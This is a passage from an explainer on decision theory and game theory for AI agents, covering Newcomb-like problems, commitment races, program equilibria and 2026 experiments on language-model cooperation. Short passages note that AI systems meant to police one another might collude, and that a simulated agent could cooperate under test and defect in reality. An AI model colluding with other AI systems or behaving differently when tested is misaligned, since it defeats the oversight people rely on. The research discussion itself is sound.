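Evidential reasoning looks much worse in the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical case, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. The chance of avoiding the cancer is 20.6% for smokers and 79.4% for non-smokers, so the evidential value of smoking is $207,000 and that of refraining is $794,000. The evidential agent gives up smoking, although doing so doesn't prevent the cancer. Critics argue that refraining is clearly irrational here, and that taking one box is irrational for the same reason. In both problems, something the agent can't affect determines whether it gets the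 million, and the agent then decides whether to accept a sure $1,000.

Ellery Eells developed the "tickle defence" to save evidential theory from this conclusion. The defence assumes that the lesion affects the choice only by producing a desire to smoke, and that the agent can notice this desire (the tickle). Once the agent knows it has the desire, smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion. The agent's chance of cancer is then the same whether or not it smokes, so it should smoke.

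An agent may not be able to observe its own inclinations well enough for this defence to work. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the defence also leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is awkward for anyone who wants to take one. If the predictor relied on an inclination that the agent can observe, the choice would again give the agent no further evidence about the prediction. To justify taking one box, the evidential theorist has to say that the prediction tracks the result of reasoning the agent hasn't finished, which no earlier feeling could reveal. This is most plausible when the other party is an exact copy of the agent.

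### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory so that an agent could take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If one calculator gives 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, any other working calculator will give the same answer. Similarly, when the agent considers cooperating, it assumes that a copy of itself and an accurate predictor's model of it would also produce "cooperate", because they compute the same function. The lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision, so the agent treats its chance of cancer as fixed whether or not it smokes.

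MacDermott and colleagues describe this as causal decision theory with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single action, and it counts the logical effects of that rule as well as the physical ones. If d is a decision rule, its value is

sum over outcomes o of P(o | do(rule = d)) × u(o)

This formula leaves out anything the agent has observed, which matters in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in a desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she expects it to pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can predict with 99% accuracy whether it will. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, and paying is not evidence of anything good. Causal and evidential agents therefore both refuse, so the driver usually leaves them behind. A functional agent pays. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent that would pay has an expected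 loss of $10,990, and one that would refuse has an expected loss of $990,000.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion (without the tickle defence) | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

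Critics can object that the functional agent in the city pays $1,000 for a ride it has already had. The theory also has a technical difficulty. A function has only one output for a given input, so an agent that asks what would happen if its function gave a different output is asking about something logically impossible. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of such questions, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their proposal compared with causal decision theory. They reply that mathematicians can reason about unproved statements that may turn out to be contradictory. Partial similarity may be a harder problem for software agents. Two models trained on overlapping data compute different functions that often give the same output, and the theory has no general method for determining how far one model's decision depends on the other's.

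### Games between transparent players

Standard game theory uses causal reasoning, because in a Nash equilibrium each player treats the others' strategies as fixed when it considers changing its own. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) studies games in which players take turns and each assumes that the others would have foreseen whatever it chose. In one example, Peter can trust Mary or walk away. If he walks away, they both get 0. If he trusts her, she can keep the deal, which gives them 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. In the standard analysis, Mary would cheat, so Peter walks away. But if Mary believes that Peter can predict her, she will reason that he would have walked away if she were going to cheat. Cheating therefore can't get her the 2, so she keeps the deal.

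Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium, as long as no player is indifferent between two outcomes. No other outcome is better for both players. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the idea to simultaneous moves. The method removes every outcome that gives a player less than it could guarantee itself, then repeats this with the remaining outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes where someone gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, so cooperating now guarantees 3, which removes mutual defection. However, some simultaneous games have no such equilibrium, and the approach depends on the players believing that they can predict one another. If Peter trusts Mary but she reasons in the standard way, she will cheat him.

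### Agents that predict themselves

An agent might arrive at such beliefs by learning. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of "embedded Bayesian agents", which predict their own actions along with everything else. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and updates them only on what it observes. For an embedded agent, each hypothesis is a whole "universe" that includes the agent's own behaviour. If the agent considers action a after history h, it updates the weight w of each universe λ by Bayes' rule:

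w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / [sum over all universes μ of w(μ | h) × μ(a | h)]

Here λ(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a in universe λ. The agent then follows the evidential rule and chooses the action with the best expected result under the updated weights.

For example, suppose an agent gives weight 0.6 to universes where its counterpart runs the same program, and 0.4 to universes where the programs are unrelated. Before it chooses, it thinks each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, the probability that its counterpart also cooperates rises from 0.5 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Cooperating is then worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. An ordinary Bayesian agent would keep the probability at 0.5 and defect, because it would expect 3 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating. The embedded agent cooperates whenever it gives "same program" a weight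 above 3/7.

That weight depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues use one that favours simple universes, in which a universe with a K-bit description gets a weight of about 2^(−K). Two similar agents take fewer bits to describe than two different ones because the description can reuse the shared parts. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits and "use the same program again" takes ten. Describing a particular unrelated counterpart of the same size takes another 1,000 bits, but there could be about 2^1000 of them, so together they have about a thousand times the weight of the copy. The copy therefore starts with a probability of roughly one in a thousand. Ten rounds of matching moves would raise this to about one in two if an unrelated counterpart would match only half the time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a prior of this kind, an agent's own policy always carries some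 information about its environment, but not that it carries enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

They also define two replacements for the Nash equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are best responses given the actual similarities between the agents. Embedded Bayesian agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth, and an embedded equilibrium under further conditions.

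The grain-of-truth condition is even harder to meet here than for ordinary Bayesian agents. The agent's prior must give positive weight to the actual universe, but that universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on that prior. Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition with reflective oracles and with a similar construction of their own, neither of which is a practical algorithm. The agent must also give every action a positive probability after every history, because otherwise it couldn't work out what that action would be evidence for.

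Like ordinary Bayesian learners, these agents can stay wrong about moves they never try, so a subjective embedded equilibrium can depend on a false belief that the agents are similar.

### How could an agent tell that the similarity is real?

In the earlier 100-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players have cooperated for 99 rounds. The counterpart may be a copy of the agent, a tit-for-tat player, or an imitator that has been waiting to defect in the last round. All three would have produced the same record. In round 100, the copy will do whatever the agent does, while the tit-for-tat player will cooperate regardless. The agent should cooperate only with the copy. This gives an imitator a reason to pass as a copy, because it earns 5 if it defects while the agent cooperates.

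A high overall rate of agreement isn't enough either. If two unrelated agents each defect 90% of the time, they will act alike in 82% of rounds, which is well above 5/7. But when one cooperates, the chance that the other does too is still only 10%. The threshold applies to the rate of agreement given each choice, which the overall rate doesn't measure.

An agent that knows how its counterpart was built has better evidence about what the counterpart will choose, though two agents on the same model can still differ. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that exact copies would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent would have different instructions even if one company had supplied both.

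Even a causal reasoner may cooperate if it has a trustworthy signal of similarity. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), players choose policies that respond to a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. In one example, each policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the measured difference is below it. A player that lowers its threshold to defect more often also increases the difference, so the other player defects more too, at half the rate. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't benefit the player if the other's cooperation is worth more than twice what the player gives up by cooperating. The player needs no evidential reasoning, because its choice of policy directly affects the signal.

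### Do similarity signals make language models cooperate?

In experiments published in August 2026, Kundu and colleagues tested how language models respond to such a signal. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten samples at each step. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

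| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Goes from never to always, with the switch to full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

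These switching points are close to what evidential reasoning implies. If a model treats the score as the chance that the other agent will make the same choice, and assumes that the other agent will otherwise defect, it should cooperate when the score is above 50%. If it assumes that the other agent will otherwise do the opposite, the threshold is 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, the first far more often. When they raised the value of a partner's cooperation by 3 points, the threshold under the first assumption fell to 20%. With increases like this, three of the models began to cooperate almost always at scores between 10% and 30%.

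The models seemed to cooperate out of self-interest. Their written reasoning, as classified by a language model, showed concern for individual payoff throughout and very little concern for joint welfare. Arguments that similar reasoners will reach the same choice appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning at high scores. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory requires.

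The models were much worse at judging whether a score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten tests, which ranged from moral dilemmas and expert knowledge to sequences of random coin tosses, but the choice of test made little difference. Of five models, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that matching coin tosses are no evidence of how an agent will play. Even so, when the coin-toss or die-roll score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated in about 25% of cases and Gemma in about 67%. A counterpart could therefore get these models to cooperate by presenting a high score from an irrelevant test.

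The result also depended on who measured the similarity. Kundu and colleagues had models play one another using real similarity scores, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual defection and 2 each for mutual cooperation. When the score was the models' rate of agreement on a hard test of expert knowledge, the average payoff was 1.02. When the models judged their own similarity from each other's answers and explanations on the same test, they rated it much higher, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. Some of the trust in these high scores was misplaced, since an agent that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because of a high score gets nothing.

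Two other studies looked at similarity without giving the models a score. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) paired language models in 276 combinations across eight games, and found that pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more. This doesn't show that the models reasoned about their similarity, because models with the same tendencies may just work together more easily. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that language-model agents that planned optimally settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Their explanation, based on the theory of embedded agents, is that each agent infers from past behaviour that its partner is similar, and then treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence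 that the partner will do the same.

Cooperation of this kind isn't always welcome. If the two pricing agents both held their prices, their shops would benefit, but customers would pay more. MacDermott and colleagues raise a similar concern about proposals to make AI systems safer by having them police one another. These proposals rely on the systems defecting against each other, but systems that reason evidentially or functionally might collude instead.

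### Which decision theory do language models favour?

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues had earlier built a set of questions to test how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. One part contains 130 questions on which causal and evidential theorists may give different answers. According to Kundu and colleagues, this work first established that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably, and Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

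Training can instead push a model towards causal answers. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, then gave it the 130 questions again. Twenty-four answers moved from evidential to causal, and two moved the other way. The training graded each response by how well it did against the others in its group, and rewarded those that beat the group's average. A response that cooperated could never beat that average, so the training favoured defection, even though a group that always cooperated would have scored higher than one that always defected.

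## When does it hurt to predict another agent, and can commitments help?

An agent that predicts well can end up worse off than one that can't predict at all, if its counterpart knows about the ability and exploits it. In the earlier game of chicken, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, they get 1 and −1 respectively, and if both go straight, each gets −10. Suppose one driver can foresee the other's choice, and the other knows this. The other driver can then decide to go straight, and the predictor will foresee this and swerve, because −1 is better than −10. Two drivers who couldn't predict each other might have played the randomised equilibrium, which is worth −0.1 to each.

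Once the other driver has decided to go straight, predicting this saves the first driver 9 points. The first driver still loses out because the other driver is confident that the first will predict the decision and give way.

An agent can also gain when its counterpart predicts that it won't yield. In a one-round version of the earlier ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder some whole number out of 10 units, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The table shows what happens when the proposer can predict the responder's rule.

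| Responder's rule | Proposer's offer | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any positive offer | 1 | 9 |
| Refuse anything below 4 | 4 | 6 |

The first rule is a best response to every offer, but the responder earns more by following the second. The second rule works only if the proposer foresees it, in which case the responder never has to refuse an offer. If the proposer instead expects the first rule and offers 1, a responder following the second refuses and both get nothing.

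### Commitment

A responder can't get the better offer just by announcing that it will refuse any offer below 4. If the proposer knows that the responder chooses each move on its merits, the proposer will offer 1 anyway, because the responder will then do better by accepting 1 than by refusing it. The responder needs a commitment that the proposer can detect.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat, as long as the other side learns of this in time. The standard example is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches. An agent that commits first can earn its Stackelberg value, which is 1 in chicken.

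An agent needs to know a lot about its counterpart to choose a good commitment. In the earlier example, the chair buyer thought the seller's lowest price was equally likely to be £720, £740, £760, £780 or £800. A binding final offer of £740 would gain the buyer £160 if the seller could accept it, but the chance of that is only 40%, so the expected gain is £64, less than the £100 from accepting £800 now. If the buyer first found out the seller's lowest price, it could commit to exactly that price and gain £140 on average. But while the buyer was finding out, the seller could commit to £800.

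### The commitment race

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that an agent that chooses only by expected consequences will give way to any commitment it learns about, so it wants to make its own commitments before it learns about anyone else's. An agent that commits without having studied its counterpart can't be swayed by the counterpart's commitments, even ones made earlier. All the agents would do better if they learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

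Agents that commit without knowing what the others have committed to can make commitments that conflict. In chicken, the choice of whether to commit is itself a game of chicken. Let p be the chance that the other driver commits without seeing what this one does. Committing is worth 1 − 11p. Waiting is worth −1 if the other driver commits and −0.1 if both wait and then play the randomised equilibrium, which averages to −0.1 − 0.9p. Committing is therefore better if p is below about 0.11.

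Agents that only want fair treatment can also come into conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different theories of fair bargaining. Suppose two agents must divide ten units of storage and get nothing if they disagree. The first can use all ten units, and the second can use at most five. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them five each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 6⅔ units for the first and 3⅓ for the second. If each commits to the theory that favours it, their demands total 11⅔ units, and each regards the other as a bully.

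One objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight destructive battles over them, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that a program can bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against and have less reputation to lose. But the argument rests on thought experiments, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big.

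### Proposed answers

An agent can choose a policy in advance and follow it even where a single move looks bad, as a functional agent does when it pays the driver who rescued it from the desert. Similar reasoning can lead a responder to refuse an offer of 1. If others can predict the policy, the agent doesn't need to throw away its steering wheel to show that it is committed, though two drivers whose policies are never to give way will still crash. The agent also has to choose the policy using its initial beliefs, which may be poor. Kokotajlo compares adopting such a policy to making many commitments at once, which could make the commitment race worse.

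Another proposal is to ignore threats that a counterpart makes only because it expects them to work. Suppose a threatener gains 4 if its target gives in and loses 1 if it carries out the threat. The threat is worth making only if the target gives in more than a fifth of the time. A threatener that can predict its target will therefore not threaten one that never gives in. However, a threatener that predicts badly, or that committed itself before predicting the target's response, will carry out its threat and harm the target.

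It is also hard to say what counts as a threat. A responder that refuses anything below 4 is prepared to hurt itself and the proposer, and it adopted this rule because it expected the rule to work. If the proposer treats the rule as a threat and ignores it, both get nothing. To apply the proposal, the agents need to agree on what each is entitled to, but the agents dividing the storage disagree about this.

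A responder can limit the damage from such disagreements by sometimes accepting offers it considers unfair. Suppose it thinks the proposer should keep at most 6, and the proposer tries to keep 9. If the responder accepts with a probability just below 6/9, the proposer expects slightly less than 6 and gains nothing from the low offer. The two agents still reach a deal almost two-thirds of the time, even if they honestly disagree about what is fair.

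Agents could also leave their commitments open to revision. In one suggested protocol, a commitment binds only after a compulsory waiting period. When the period ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and its decision can depend on what the others decide. Agents can therefore back out if they discover that their commitments conflict. But if an agent is known to do this, its counterpart has a reason to keep its own commitment until that agent withdraws, so the race to commit may become a contest over who withdraws last.

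The question is still unsettled, as one proposed solution shows. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent agent could resist influence by making its own commitment before simulating its counterpart. Four days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that when two agents' commitments overlap slightly, the method can stop the small conflict from turning into a disaster.

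### Programs that read each other

A commitment is less likely to conflict with another agent's if it depends on what that agent commits to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two everyday examples. In a contract, each side binds itself on condition that the other does. Shops that promise to match any competitor's price remove each other's reason to undercut, which can keep prices as high as a monopolist would set them.

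In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a very general form of conditional commitment. Each player submits a program that will play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses an action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different one.

CliqueBot is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating if the other program's code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, and neither player needs to treat its choice as evidence about the other's.

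*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's general result. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so the extortionate split from the earlier section, 3.73 to 1.91, is also the outcome of a program equilibrium. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle which equilibrium to play, and each could race to commit to the one it prefers.

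CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would defect against each other if they differed by even a comment, which has no effect on what a program does. If two companies wrote the same rule separately, their programs would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that examine what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

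Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

1. The programs' code shows that if A has a proof, then B is true, and if B has a proof, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would provide a proof of each statement. So if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
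3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
4. The system can prove the conclusion of step 2, so "A and B" has a proof. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to share any code, and they can use somewhat different proof systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring, before it cooperates, a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

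A real program can't search for proofs forever, so the 2016 paper proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since checked many of these results with the proof-checking language Lean. It also examines a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, although its rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, because the reasoning that gives two FairBots a proof of cooperation gives these programs a proof of defection. When the program plays a length-limited FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. The outcomes of some other pairings are still unknown and depend on whether one program can prove, within its own limit, that another program's search will fail.

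*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept for cooperation between AI agents. As Cooper and colleagues note, the main practical obstacle is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

### Cooperation by simulation

An agent could instead simulate its opponent's program, but two agents that both do this face the endless regress described earlier. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

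When two such programs meet, one may simulate the other, which may simulate the first in turn, but each new step has a chance ε of being the last. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulated, so the first program cooperates too. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat. A program that always defects gets 5 in the 5% of cases where its opponent cooperates without simulating it and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

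The method works even if the opponent's code is too complicated to analyse. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that this program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, so designers don't all have to choose the same method.

With three players, a program that simulates both of the others can start two new simulations at every step, and the total can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program draw a random number of steps and simulate the others with fewer steps remaining. If all the programs share random numbers, they can reach almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs based on simulation can't reach all of these outcomes without shared random numbers.

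### When simulation has a cost

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other and must pay to do so. In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it isn't, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without simulation, Alice expects theft and keeps her money in the bank.

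Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In the new equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. Each player's probabilities make the other indifferent:

- Blind trust costs Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 in stolen savings, exactly the price of a simulation.
- Cheating earns the company $150,000 in the sixth of cases where Alice doesn't check, an average of $25,000, exactly what it earns by being honest.

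Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If the price of simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would simulate just as often, but the company would cheat only 1% of the time. The original equilibrium, in which Alice walks away, remains possible at either price.

Simulation can also hurt the player that uses it. In the following game, the simulator chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

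| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always prefers Left, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. If the row player is sure to simulate, the column player knows it will get 1 if it plays Left, because the row player will play Down, and 2 if it plays Right, because the row player will play Up. It therefore plays Right, and the row player's payoff falls to 1. Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation can hurt the simulator in this way even when it is free and voluntary.

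In another of their examples, simulation hurts both players. Two people could start a profitable business together, but one could then simulate the other's choice of password and steal the profits. The other foresees this and refuses to join, so both miss out on a deal they would have made if simulation had been too expensive.

### Language models as readers

Programs that play well against arbitrary code have been hard to write. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three entrants in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code ignored that code and played at random. Language models offer another way to read code, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses them as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies.

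Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that randomise. Predictions with a 12% error rate fall well short of proof, and the test covers only one very simple partner.

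Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, and rewrite them after reading the opponent's previous version. In a simulation where more successful types of agent became more common, the population playing the prisoner's dilemma could settle on agents instructed to cooperate honestly or on agents instructed to deceive, so readable code allowed cooperation but did not guarantee it. In the more complicated Coin Game, agents instructed only to maximise their payoff took over.

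Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player either split 60 units equally with another or took them all. A language model read both players' strategies and worked out which of these the first player's strategy implied. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share with exactly those players that would share in return, and the least successful was always to take. A language model can recognise the same rule in different words, which CliqueBot can't, but it can also misread a cooperative strategy as a hostile one. Such mistakes are harmful because players gained about five times as much from receiving a share as they lost by giving one.

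### What would AI agents have to verify?

An agent that reads or simulates another agent's program first needs to know that it has the right program. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other agent could supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. For a language-model agent, the program would have to include the model, its instructions, its tools and any way for its owner to intervene, because changing any of these could change how the agent behaves.

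A simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, because otherwise it can cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. Kovařík and colleagues expect this condition to become harder to meet as AI agents become more capable.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general limit for programs that have only partial information about each other. If each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those already possible without any transparency. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. Black-box tests, which show only how a program responds to chosen inputs, have this weakness because a program can pass every test and still defect on an input that it can distinguish from the tests.

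In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency generally led to more cooperation. They treat this partly as a warning, because it adds to the earlier concern that AI systems meant to police one another might collude. They suggest that designers should control how much such systems can learn about each other.

Companies may not want to reveal their agents' code anyway. A seller that could read the chair buyer's program would learn that the chairs are worth £900 to the buyer, and could commit to a price just below that. The buyer would do better to prove a single fact, for example by having a payment service certify that its agent can't spend more than £780. The seller would still have to check that the buyer can't raise the limit or send a second agent with a higher one.

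## How well do language-model agents use their predictions of others?

A language model may predict a seller's next concession correctly and still make a poor offer. Several experiments published in 2026 therefore measured prediction and choice separately. In two of them, the models could have done better with the information they had about their counterparts. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

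### Finding patterns in rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people at rock-paper-scissors. An earlier study had recorded 411 people playing 300-round matches against 15 bots. Some bots followed a fixed habit in 90% of rounds, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. The others looked for patterns in the opponent's moves and played to beat the move they predicted. Four models from 2025 played the same bots: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-source GPT OSS 120B.

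The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 beat the fixed-habit bots more often than people did. These models found the bots' patterns much sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex of these bots. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the match went on, perhaps because it couldn't use a long record.

To find out how the players might be choosing, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. Each program predicted a player's next move and was scored on accuracy and simplicity. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B counted only how often the opponent played each move. The programs for the Gemini models counted how often each move followed each previous move, which takes a table of nine numbers. The program for GPT-5.1 used a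 table of 27 numbers.

A simple count can't reveal that a bot cycles through rock, paper and scissors, but the nine-number table shows that paper usually follows rock. People could still learn to beat such a bot, because their program also tracked how well each move had done after each combination of the two players' last moves. It could learn a good reply without predicting the bot's next move.

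These programs are only hypotheses about how the players choose. They also describe average play, and Wang and colleagues expect expert players to use richer models of their opponents than most people do.

### Internal and stated estimates

A player can lose because it predicted badly or because it chose badly, and its win rate doesn't show which. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) separated the two causes by examining the internals of three models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

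As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates some fact from these numbers:

estimate = W × h + b

Here h is the hidden state, and W and b are weights that the researchers fit on games where they know the right answer. They then test the formula on new games. If it gives the right answers there too, the model had the information available, in a simple form, when it chose its action.

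In the main experiment, the model saw the payoffs of a two-player game with two actions, A and B, and a record of up to 30 rounds. Its opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model didn't know. A probe estimated this probability from the model's hidden state just before it chose its next action. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model for its estimate. They ran similar tests on the game's equilibrium, on opponents' cards in a small poker game, and on a word game with a hidden impostor. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five tests. The fifth, which concerned a secret word, required a cruder method than a trained probe.

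A probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the hidden state. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw record of the game. This formula estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, a task close to simple counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium, while the probe did much better, so the language model must have done some of the computation.

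### From estimate to action

The models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had played a best response to their internal estimates. This figure counts any improvement, however small. It also compares a definite choice with the probabilities the model gave to both actions, so any probability on the worse action counts against the model.

Llama's average payoff was only 34% of the way from that of random play to that of the best possible play. A best response to its internal estimate of others' behaviour would have achieved 96% of the remaining gain.

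One cause was a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but usually a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Listing B first did not remove this bias.

Sobotka and colleagues also changed the model's hidden state directly, pushing it towards a different estimate of the opponent's strategy. In about 70% of trials (50% would be chance), this moved the model's choices closer to those it would make against an opponent using that strategy. Writing the internal estimate into the prompt changed the model's choices much more, but didn't consistently raise its payoffs.

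The researchers couldn't look inside commercial models, so they compared those models' choices with their stated estimates. GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), which reasoned in writing before answering, gave much more accurate estimates in almost all tests, and the preference for particular letters mostly disappeared. GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) answered without such reasoning. Its gap between prediction and action had nearly closed in two-action games, where a best response to its own stated estimate would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games. The gap was wider in three-action games, where the figure was 28.1%.

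### Knowing what the other side wants

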